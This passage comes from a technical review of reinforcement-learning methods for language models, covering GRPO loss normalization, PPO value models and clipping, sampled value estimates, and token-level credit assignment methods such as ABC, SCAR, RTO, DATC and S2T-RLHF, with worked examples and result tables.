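Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division in Dr. GRPO, whose advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor. He adds that this has a drawback, because a hard problem with a single correct answer may be where the policy has most to learn. With a learned reward model, the evidence favours dropping the division. In Li and colleagues' diversity experiments, described earlier, this change alone improved GRPO's scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and creative writing.

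Standard GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so each token's push is the advantage divided by the response's length. The derivation of the policy gradient does not require this division. Suppose two poor responses both have an advantage of −0.5, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 400. Each token of the short response gets a push of −0.005, and each token of the long one only −0.00125, so training discourages long poor responses less than short ones. Among good responses, the short ones get the stronger push per token.

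One alternative is to divide by the total number of tokens in the batch, and another is to divide by a constant such as the maximum length. Lambert compares all three on two responses of 4 and 7 tokens that both have an advantage of 2:

| Loss divided by | Gradient per token, 4 tokens | Gradient per token, 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each response's length | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Total tokens in the batch | 0.18 | 0.18 |
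| Fixed maximum length of 7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Both alternatives treat all tokens equally, which gives a longer response more total influence. But if memory limits require splitting a batch into parts and adding up the gradients, the balance between short and long responses can change or even reverse. Lambert reports that RLHF developers often choose the method that is most stable or has the least noisy loss. Reward models can also favour long answers, so if responses grow longer during training, developers can't tell from that alone whether the reward or the division is responsible.

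### Predicting the reward partway through

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, computes a separate advantage for each token with the help of a value model. This second network predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. Developers usually initialize it from the supervised model or the reward model and train it alongside the policy, minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards the finished responses receive.

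The value model can provide a separate baseline for each token. If V(s_t) is its prediction just before token t, the token's advantage is R − V(s_t). Subtracting V(s_t) leaves the expected gradient unchanged even if the prediction is poor, because V(s_t) depends only on the text before the token.

The value model can also replace the final reward. The advantage is then the change in the prediction from before the token to after it:

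$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r_t is the reward that arrives at token t, which is zero until the last token apart from the token's share of the KL charge. This removes the noise from everything the policy writes afterwards, but it makes the update depend on the accuracy of the value model. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) interpolates between the two with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

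$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Take a response of four tokens with a final reward of 1 and no KL charge, for which the value model predicts 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 before the successive tokens:

| Token | Prediction before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
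| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With λ = 0, the first token gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the second gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 because the prediction fell after it. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and each token gets the final reward minus the prediction before it, so the second token gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the predictions are exact, both settings give the same average update over many responses.

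The settings λ = 0 and λ = 1 differ when the value model is wrong. Suppose it predicts an expected reward of 0.4 before the third token, but the true value is 0.6. With λ = 0, the second token receives −0.1 instead of +0.1, so the policy learns to avoid a helpful token. More samples don't correct this if the value model repeats the mistake. With λ = 1, the wrong prediction changes only the third token's baseline, which adds noise but no bias.

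Even the common default of λ = 0.95 relies heavily on the value model in long responses. For a token 100 places before the end, the last term of the sum has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If that token was a mistake but the value model's estimates don't reflect the mistake until the response ends, almost none of the correction reaches the token.

### Clipping

PPO also limits how far the policy moves on one batch. Developers often make several updates on the same responses, and after the first one the responses no longer come from the current policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it, and clips that ratio:

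$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The policy π_old generated the batch and is not the reference model. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10% under π_old. If its advantage is positive, it stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 12%. If its advantage is negative, it stops once its probability falls below 8%. But if updates for other tokens have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 7%, that token keeps its full gradient, because the unclipped term is then the smaller of the two.

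The limit is relative, so a token whose probability started at 0.1% stops contributing at 0.12%. Lambert warns that rare but important tokens can drop out of the update this way. He describes alternatives including GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response because the reward is also per response, and CISPO, which caps the ratio but keeps every token's gradient.

How much clipping matters depends on the number of updates per batch. With a single update, every ratio is 1 and clipping never applies. In Ahmadian and colleagues' RLHF experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it helped slightly if anything. *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for training chat models, used four PPO passes per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large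 Language Models* (2026) reports that with eight or more passes per batch, GRPO clipped a growing share of tokens and training collapsed for most of the models tested, so clipping does not guarantee stability when developers reuse responses heavily.

### Does the value model earn its cost?

PPO can require four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't need the last one. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on TL;DR and on HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using learned reward models. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained policies' responses beat those in the datasets:

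| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Value model as baseline only (λ = 1, no clipping) | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the clearest test of the value model as a baseline. Replacing the value model with one moving average raised the win rate by 0.3 to 3 points, so its token-by-token predictions brought no benefit. RLOO gains more by comparing several responses to the same prompt, which requires generating more text. In a separate test of PPO with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, the reward fell each time λ was lowered, as expected if the value model's errors did more harm than the noise it removed. Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that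 noise is less of a problem in RLHF because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step.

The large gap for Llama is weaker evidence about value models in general. PPO's responses there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. Responses that short probably mean the run went wrong, because of either poor value estimates or poor settings. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not study overoptimization, so they don't show how the methods compare once the reward model becomes unreliable.

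Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that a carefully tuned PPO can also have a poor value model. They used mathematics problems with program-checked answers. To measure the true value of an unfinished solution, they had the policy complete it 256 times and calculated the share of correct answers. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value model scored the best one highest. For most of training, its accuracy was little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

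Yet the value model scored well on the usual measure of quality, with predictions that explained between 70% and 90% of the variance in the rewards. A value model can reach that range without any information about individual steps. If the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, predicting only each group's success rate explains 81% of the variance. A token's advantage depends on differences between neighbouring predictions, which can be tiny compared with the differences between problems.

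Some researchers conclude that developers should train the value model better instead of removing it. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces PPO's failures on long reasoning tasks to starting the value model from the reward model and setting λ to 0.95, both habits carried over from RLHF. Reward models learn to score finished responses, so their scores for unfinished ones can be systematically wrong. In the paper's experiments, responses became much shorter early in training, and performance fell at the same time. This supports the view that a badly trained value model can ruin PPO, but the problem is less severe for chat responses of a few hundred tokens.

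*VRPO* (2025) comes closer to RLHF because it studies noisy rewards, including on dialogue. It uses a frozen language model to guide the value model and filters the information the value model receives, to help it smooth out errors in the reward. The method outperformed both PPO and GRPO on mathematics, science and dialogue. Its experiments with rule-based rewards covered only mathematics and science, with one dataset per model, and the paper says the method doesn't handle every kind of reward noise. A value model can average out random errors, but if the reward model consistently overrates a phrase, an accurate value model will predict the inflated score.

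The case for using the ordinary PPO value model on chat responses scored by a reward model is therefore weak. The value model can double the memory needed for training, and the direct comparison found no gain from it even as a baseline. Better value models may change this, particularly for long responses, but showing it would require comparing them with RLOO using the same learned reward and equal computing resources. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, still describes the quality of PPO's value estimates in RLHF as debated.

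### Sampling what might have followed

A value is an average over possible endings, and a language model can generate those endings directly. Kazemnejad and colleagues use this in VinePPO, which replaces the value model with samples. At each step of a solution, the policy receives the text so far and completes it K times. The average reward of these completions is the estimated value:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\text{completion}_k), \qquad \hat A_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

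If three of nine completions sampled from just before a step succeed, and six of nine sampled from just after it succeed, the step's advantage is 6/9 − 3/9, or about 0.33. Every token in the step gets this advantage. The completions are used only to estimate values, not to train the policy.

The estimate is unbiased for any K but noisy. With K = 9 and a true success rate of 50%, its standard deviation is about 0.17, and most steps change the chance of success by far less than that. Unlike a value model's systematic errors, this noise averages out over many updates. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that accuracy improved as K rose from 1 to 3 to 9.

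They compared VinePPO with PPO on two mathematics datasets, keeping all other settings the same and using a program to check the answers. VinePPO reached higher accuracy with both models they tested and also outperformed RLOO and GRPO. The costs look different depending on how one measures them:

| | RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update, compared with PPO | up to 5 times as long | up to 2 times as long |
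| Updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time to match it | 3 times less | 1.51 times less |

VinePPO also saves the 112 gigabytes of memory that the value model and its optimizer need at 7 billion parameters. But a ten-step solution needs 90 completions when K = 9, which is about as much text as 50 full solutions if the steps are equally long. Software that generates many completions in parallel keeps the slowdown much smaller than the increase in text. A learned reward model would also have to score every completion, and essays and advice don't divide into steps as naturally as proofs do.

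These results seem to contradict Ahmadian and colleagues' view that partial responses don't matter, but the two experiments used different tasks and rewards. A single wrong step can invalidate a proof, whereas many parts of a chat response may each contribute a little to its score. Both teams found that PPO's standard value model added little. VinePPO shows that accurate credit for each step can help on mathematics, but it doesn't show that the benefit would justify the extra computation in RLHF.

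The methods in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) take a failed solution, return to a point partway through and sample a group of new endings. They train on these endings instead of using them only to estimate values. GRPO compares the endings with one another, and the update applies only to the tokens after the reset. Because the endings share the same beginning, the differences in reward can't come from anything before the reset. The batch also includes an ordinary GRPO group that starts from the prompt.

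One version, RRPO, chooses the reset point at random. The other, SRPO, prompts the model to find its first mistake and resets to just before it. The theory behind SRPO assumes a perfect way to tell where a better choice was available. Under that assumption, if only one in ten points offers a better choice, resetting to those points needs a hundredth as many samples as resetting at random, and the guaranteed improvement per update is about five times as large.

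The model's own judgement is less reliable than that but still useful. SRPO outperformed GRPO and RRPO across ten reasoning benchmarks, and on programming problems it learned two to three times as fast. When the text before the reset contained no error, new endings fixed the solution nearly twice as often as when an error remained. All these experiments used program-checked rewards, which make it clear when a response has failed. With a reward model, developers would have to decide which scores count as failures, and a response can be mediocre without any identifiable mistake.

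Sampling new endings also assumes that the policy can resume from the same point. Zhang cautions that feeding a text back into a model doesn't exactly restore the original computation's state, and the small differences can add noise to estimates of token credit. He recommends measuring this noise by repeating continuations that should be identical before attributing differences in reward to a particular token.

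## Can the score be divided among the tokens that earned it?

Sampling continuations gives each token its own advantage, but the policy has to generate many extra endings. It takes less compute to divide the reward model's score for the whole response among the tokens, which gives the policy rewards throughout the response instead of one at the end. Whether this helps depends on how each token's share is determined, and a careless division can reinforce the wrong tokens.

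### Rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Suppose developers add 0.1 to the reward for every polite phrase. Ten such phrases earn a full point, so the best policy now pads its responses with them. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this problem, potential-based reward shaping. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every unfinished response and rewards each token for the change it causes:

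$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here s_t is the prompt together with the tokens before token t. (With a discount factor γ, the first term becomes γΦ(s_{t+1}), but RLHF doesn't discount.) The finished response has a potential of zero. Over a whole response, all the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t = 0 - \Phi(x)$$

The remaining term depends only on the prompt x, so it shifts the total reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, if Φ is 0.1 times the number of polite phrases so far, the policy receives 0.1 for each phrase and loses the whole sum at the last token.

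This holds for any potential Φ, including a useless one. The most helpful choice is the expected final reward, V(s_t). A token's shaped reward is then r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), the quantity δ_t that PPO tries to estimate with its value model.

Dividing a score also leaves the best policy unchanged if the shares add up to the score, because every response earns the same total as before. However, this doesn't guarantee that each update moves the policy towards higher scores. When PPO computes a token's advantage, it counts only the rewards from that token onwards, on the assumption that the token can't affect earlier rewards. This assumption holds for potential-based rewards, because the earlier rewards add up to Φ(s_t) − Φ(x), which depends only on the text before the token. It can fail if the shares are computed from the finished response, because an earlier token's share can then depend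 on later tokens, and the update ignores that part of the later tokens' effect.

### Attention weights

Attention Based Credit (ABC), which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes the shares from inside the reward model. Attention weights determine how much each position contributes to the representation from which the model computes its score. If a_t is the final layer's weight on token t, and the weights add up to one, the token's reward is

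$$r_t = a_t\, r_\phi(x,y)$$

The reward model computes these weights anyway, so ABC adds little computation. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.2 seconds per training step with ABC and 11.7 with ordinary PPO.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, doubt that attention measures contribution, because much of the processing that determines the score happens in earlier layers and attention weights can't be negative. In one example, a film review says that some scenes were "disturbing to sit through" but that the story was moving. ABC put much of the reward on the final full stop and could not give the negative phrase a negative share.

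ABC's token rewards also depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. They all have the same sign as the total score, so adding a constant to every score can turn them all from negative to positive.

### Differences between prefix scores

Another source of token credit is the reward model's score for an unfinished response. The method RED, as Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, describe it, rewards each token for the change in score that it causes:

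$$r_t = r_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x, y_{<t})$$

This is potential-based shaping with the prefix score as the potential, so it doesn't change which policy is best. A constant added to all scores also cancels out. The method needs little extra computation if the reward model processes text from left to right, because a single pass produces an internal representation at every position, and the output layer can turn each one into a score. Zhang's survey describes RED slightly differently, as a linear probe that estimates each token's contribution from these representations.

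The difficulty is the one that affects value models started from a reward model: reward models learn from complete responses. Suppose a user asks whether Pluto was ever a planet, and the policy answers "Pluto was a planet until 2006." The table compares invented prefix scores with the average final score the policy would get by continuing from each point:

| Text added | Prefix score | Credit | Expected final score | Credit |
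|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0 | | 1.0 | |
| Pluto was | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| a planet | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| until | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.9 | +1.1 |
| 2006. | 2.0 | +3.5 | 2.0 | +0.1 |

A response that stops at "until" is bad, so a reward model may reasonably give it −1.5. But the policy doesn't stop there, and after "until" it will almost certainly write the right year. The word deserves most of the credit, even though the difference in prefix scores makes it look like a mistake.

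The harm this does depends on the algorithm. PPO with λ = 1 adds up the credits from "until" to the end, which gives 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0, before it subtracts the value model's baseline. The faulty prefix score then changes only the baseline. An algorithm that uses each token's credit directly as that token's advantage makes "until" less likely, even though the response deserved a high score.

### Shapley values

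Cooperative game theory offers a rule for dividing a joint result, the Shapley value. Cao and colleagues apply it to text in their method SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards). They split a response into N units, which can be words, phrases or sentences, and define v(S) as the reward model's score when only the units in the set S remain and blanks replace the others. A unit's share is the average change in score when it joins the units already present, over all possible orders of joining:

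$$\text{SV}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,N\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The shares add up to the full score, units with equal contributions get equal shares, and a unit that never changes the score gets nothing. Unlike ABC's shares, they can be negative in a good response. In the film review, SCAR gave "disturbing to sit through" negative credit.

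These properties make the division fair, but a fair share isn't always a useful training signal. Take two possible descriptions of a film, with empty text scoring 0:

| Response | First word alone | Second word alone | Both words | Share of "never" | Share of second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never dull | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| never fun | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In "never dull", adding "dull" first lowers the score by one and adding it after "never" raises the score by one, so its average share is zero. The same calculation gives "fun" zero in "never fun". Once the policy has written "never", its next word decides whether the response scores 1 or −1, but both words get the same reward from that point on, so an update that ignores earlier rewards can't teach the policy which is better. Prefix differences would give "dull" +1 and "fun" −1.

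SCAR can avoid this by leaving part of the score at the end. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets how much of it to divide:

$$R_t = \alpha\,\text{SV}_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\;r_\phi(x,y)$$

where SV_t is a unit's share, paid at its last token. With α = 0.5, "dull" earns 0.5 and "fun" earns −0.5. Cao and colleagues state a theorem that the best policy is the same for every α, and describe both ABC and SCAR as potential-based shaping. The claim about the best policy follows from the unchanged total. But the shares can't be differences in a potential that depends only on the text so far, because the share of "never" changes with the word after it.

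Computing exact Shapley values for 20 units requires about a million scores, one for each subset. SCAR therefore uses Owen values, an approximation that arranges the units in nested groups and treats the other groups as indivisible blocks. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of units. Even so, Chen and colleagues measured 27.0 seconds per training step, more than twice as long as ordinary PPO takes. The reward model must also score texts full of gaps, which resemble its training data even less than prefixes do.

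Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on film reviews, TL;DR summaries and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset, using models with up to 7 billion parameters and five random seeds. They also included a simple baseline that spreads the score evenly over all tokens:

| Average reward on test prompts | Score at the end | Spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
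| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpfulness | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The even division also provides frequent rewards, but it helps only slightly on two tasks and hurts on the third, so SCAR's advantage comes from where it puts the reward. Language model judges preferred SCAR to ordinary PPO in 61.2% of comparisons on summaries and 56.3% on helpfulness, and to ABC in 60.3% and 54.9%. In a timing comparison on summaries with one run of each method, phrase-level SCAR also reached a higher reward for the same computing time, but token-level SCAR fell behind ABC.

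### Token rewards from a DPO model

A policy trained with DPO provides token rewards without any partial scoring. Its log-ratio to the reference model splits naturally into one term per token:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

With β = 0.1, a token that DPO made twice as likely gets a reward of 0.1 × log 2, about 0.07. If DPO found the exact optimum, these terms would add up to r(x, y) − β log Z(x), as the closed form of π* implies. Rafailov and colleagues later showed that each term equals the token's reward plus the change in the expected KL-penalized reward, which makes it a potential-based reward with the best possible potential.

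RTO (Reinforced Token Optimization), by Zhong and colleagues, brings such rewards into PPO. It requires training a DPO model first and running it on every new response. There is also a limit to what these rewards can teach. If PPO uses them alone and keeps the same β for its KL penalty, its objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{DPO}}]$$

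The best policy is then the DPO policy itself, so any improvement has to come from a different penalty or from adding a separate reward model's score. The separate reward model matters because Swamy and colleagues found that DPO policies predict people's choices less accurately than reward models of the same size. Chen and colleagues likewise object that RTO inherits the weaknesses of DPO's preference model.

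### Gradients of the reward model

A reward model is a differentiable function of its input, which offers another way to estimate what a token contributes. The model represents each token by a vector, its embedding e_t. Replacing that embedding with another one, e′, changes the score by approximately

$$\nabla_{e_t} r_\phi \cdot (e' - e_t)$$

P2T, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses the reward model's gradients to estimate the effect of replacing tokens. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, so it covers all possible replacements.

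Hu and colleagues go further with Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), published in October 2026. They ask what would happen to the score if the policy made the sampled token slightly more likely. This depends on the other tokens as well, because their probabilities have to fall. DATC first compares every candidate token b with the average candidate:

$$C_t(b) = \nabla_{e_t} r_\phi \cdot \Big(W_b - \sum_c \pi(c)\,W_c\Big)$$

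where W_b is the reward model's embedding of b, and π(c) is short for the policy's probability of token c at this position. It then calculates how closely the update that favours the sampled token y_t agrees with the direction that raises the score:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\pi(y_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_b \pi(b)^2\,C_t(b)\Big]$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the response's group, with a lower limit so that near ties don't produce huge values.

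Suppose only two tokens are possible, the sampled one has a predicted score two points higher than the other, and σ = 1. Then d_t is 0.5 if the policy gave each token a probability of 50%, but only 0.036 if it gave the sampled token 90%, because that token's probability has little room to rise. DATC therefore gives most credit to tokens where the policy gave substantial probability to more than one option and the reward model's gradient predicts a higher score for one of them.

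In its last step, DATC turns these credits into weights on the ordinary GRPO advantage A:

$$\tilde A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}}$$

The weights of the T tokens average 1. Before computing them, DATC rescales the credits within each response, and it raises τ until all weights lie between 1/4 and 4. Suppose three tokens have rescaled credits of 1, 0 and −1, and τ = 1. If A = 1, their weights are about 2.0, 0.73 and 0.27, so the first token is reinforced most. If A = −1, the order of the weights reverses, so the third token is discouraged most.

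Besides dividing the score, these weights make the gradient act as a second source of reward. Suppose the same response gets an advantage of +1 half the time and −1 the other half, depending on the other responses in its group. Ordinary GRPO pushes each token up and down equally, for an average of zero. With DATC, the first token's average push is (2.0 − 0.27)/2, or about +0.86, and the third token's is about −0.86. This extra reward can speed up learning if the gradient is right, but the shaping theorem doesn't cover it.

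Hu and colleagues prove that the new weights give at least as large a predicted improvement as equal ones. The prediction comes from the same gradient and treats the token probabilities as separately adjustable, though in a real network they share parameters. To test this simplification, the researchers compared single updates from the same starting point on 100 batches. DATC had the larger predicted gain in every batch even when they accounted for shared parameters, and the simplified prediction explained about 35% of the variance in the size of this gain. Both results still depend on the gradient correctly predicting the effect of substituting other tokens, but an embedding gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing "safe" with "unsafe" is a large one.

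**How well the gradient works in training.** Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Each run used 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts with eight responses each and a frozen public reward model. They ran the competing methods themselves with the same optimization settings:

| Method | Reward-model score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v2 |
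|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 3.8 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| GRPO | 10.9 | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T | 11.0 | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| RED | 6.1 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| DATC | 13.4 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each response | 10.7 | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| DATC, ignoring direction | −4.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Shuffling the same weights among the tokens lowered the AlpacaEval win rate below GRPO's, so DATC's gain depends on which tokens get the large weights. The last variant, which keeps the size of each gradient but drops its direction, left the policy worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Consistent mistakes in token credit accumulate over many updates, so dividing the score poorly is riskier than not dividing it.

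Seven people also compared the four methods' responses to 120 new prompts and voted for the best. DATC won on 65.0% of the prompts, GRPO on 16.7%, P2T on 15.0% and RED on 3.3%. The gain is therefore less likely to reflect only the preferences of automatic judges. Length doesn't seem to explain it either, since DATC's responses on this model were shorter than GRPO's by the end of training.

RED's poor result is harder to interpret. Zhang reports that RED improved PPO over equal credit for all tokens in the original experiments, but here it did much worse than equal credit. The original experiments used a value model, which can correct for misleading prefix scores, as the Pluto example shows. GRPO has no value model. Hu and colleagues also used the same settings for all methods, which may suit RED badly. Their experiment shows only that RED failed in this training setup, so prefix differences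 may still work in others.

DATC's advantage also varied with the starting model. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 1.6 points across DATC's three seeds. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 21.6% to 27.1%. All runs lasted 250 rounds, so a higher final score may partly reflect faster learning rather than a better end point.

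DATC added between 5.7% and 9.1% to the computing time. However, it needs access to the reward model's gradients, and the policy and reward model must share a vocabulary so that the candidate tokens correspond.

### How fine should the division be?

Dividing a score into smaller parts reduces the reward in each part without reducing the error proportionally. If every prefix score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, a token's credit, which is the difference between two prefix scores, has an error of about 0.28. In a response of 200 tokens that earns two points, the average credit per token is 0.01, so the error is 28 times as large as the credit. If the same response is divided into ten sentences, the average credit is 0.2 and the error is only 1.4 times as large. The error per sentence is still about 0.28 because the errors in the prefix scores within a sentence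 cancel when its tokens' credits are added.

MA-RLHF, by Chai and colleagues, groups tokens into larger units called macro actions, which reduces the number of steps between a choice and the final reward. If every five tokens form one macro action, a correction from 100 tokens later is 20 steps away. In PPO with λ = 0.95, this raises its weight from about 0.6% to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. However, all five tokens get the same advantage, and groups of a fixed size can split a phrase.

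Segment boundaries can be better when they follow the structure of the text. SCAR treats each phrase found by a grammar parser as a segment. Segment Policy Optimization, which Zhang describes for reasoning with checkable answers, splits a solution where a new subproblem begins and estimates each segment's value from sampled continuations.

In S2T-RLHF (sentence-to-token RLHF), published in July 2026, Chen and colleagues argue for dividing the score among sentences. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and a single token usually can't be judged that way. In their view, assigning credit to units smaller than the ones people judge amplifies the reward model's noise.

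Their method works in two stages:

1. It deletes one word from a sentence, asks the reward model for a new score, and repeats this up to three times per sentence. From the changes in score and in the sentence's embedding, it estimates which direction of meaning the score depends on. A bargaining rule from game theory then turns these estimates into a share ω_s for each sentence s.
2. A small network assigns each token a share c of its sentence's credit.

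The product w_t = ω_s c is the token's weight. In practice, S2T-RLHF doesn't pay separate rewards for sentences and tokens. Like DATC, it multiplies one advantage by non-negative weights:

$$A_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big]$$

Here w̄ is the average weight, and λ (unrelated to PPO's λ) sets how far the weights may depart from equal credit. If a response has a positive advantage, even its worst sentence becomes more likely, though possibly by less than the others.

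It is also unclear what the small network learns. It trains together with the policy on the loss −A_t log π_θ. For a response with a positive advantage, this loss falls when the network shifts weight to tokens that were already likely under the policy, whether or not they contributed to the score. Training the network beforehand did not make runs more stable, and Chen and colleagues conclude that stability comes from limiting the weights.

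To test their claim about noise, they trained the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B on the HH dataset with three random seeds. The table gives the average step-to-step change in PPO's objective, in the first 1,000 steps and in steps 5,000 to 6,000, together with two late measurements. The first of these is the KL divergence from the reference model, and the second is how widely the reward varies within a batch:

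| Credit | Change in objective, early | Change in objective, late | KL divergence, late | Reward variance, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 0.0113 ± 0.0337 | 0.0111 ± 0.0256 | 0.0052 ± 0.0014 | 0.24 ± 0.33 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 ± 0.0220 | 0.0087 ± 0.0213 | 0.0062 ± 0.0019 | 0.40 ± 0.46 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 ± 0.0234 | 0.0095 ± 0.0170 | 0.0090 ± 0.0026 | 0.43 ± 0.41 |
| S2T-RLHF | 0.0010 ± 0.0130 | 0.0072 ± 0.0136 | 0.0084 ± 0.0029 | 0.45 ± 0.42 |

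These results give the claim little support. The objective changed less with token credit than with no division, and most differences are smaller than their error ranges. Token credit moved the policy furthest from the reference model, but S2T-RLHF moved it nearly as far. Both also reached a higher reward than sentence credit, so the extra distance may only mean the policy learned more.

The "tokens only" variant isn't a clean test either, because it gives every sentence the same total share. A token in a five-word sentence therefore gets four times the average weight of a token in a 20-word sentence. Chen and colleagues removed this imbalance by making each sentence's share proportional to its length, and the early change in the objective fell from 0.0062 to 0.0023. Much of the apparent instability of token credit may therefore come from giving short and long sentences equal shares.

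Finer credit also did better when GPT-4o-mini judged the final responses. S2T-RLHF beat its sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% and its token-only version by 48.6% to 41.6%, so token credit alone came closer to the full method than sentence credit alone. S2T-RLHF also beat SCAR by 48.1% to 43.1%, although SCAR or ABC did better on some safety datasets.

The most striking evidence for the claim comes from training each method once at about three times the usual learning rate. With ABC and SCAR, the reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while S2T-RLHF remained stable. Unlike ABC and SCAR, S2T-RLHF also limits how far any token's advantage can depart from the others, so these runs don't show whether that limit or the use of sentences prevented the collapse.

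DATC's results suggest that limiting the weights matters more than which unit of text receives credit. DATC assigns credit to single tokens but limits their weights, and it clearly improved on GRPO. Lowering the maximum weight from 4 to 2 reduced its AlpacaEval win rate from 49.6% to 41.5%, and raising it to 8 reduced the win rate to 46.0%. No published study compares DATC with S2T-RLHF using the same reward model, but DATC requires much less computation. S2T-RLHF increases training time by 81.5%, mostly because it repeatedly scores altered sentences.

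### When even the sign is unknown

All these methods assume that each token has a true contribution to estimate. Zhang proves that the text, the action and the reward may not be enough to determine even whether the action helped or did harm.

His example has a hidden condition Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The visible text is always the same. The action always matches the hidden condition, so action 0 occurs when Z = 0 and action 1 when Z = 1, and the reward is always 1. Two different worlds fit these observations:

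| | Z = 0, action 0 (observed) | Z = 0, action 1 (never observed) | Z = 1, action 0 (never observed) | Z = 1, action 1 (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| World 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

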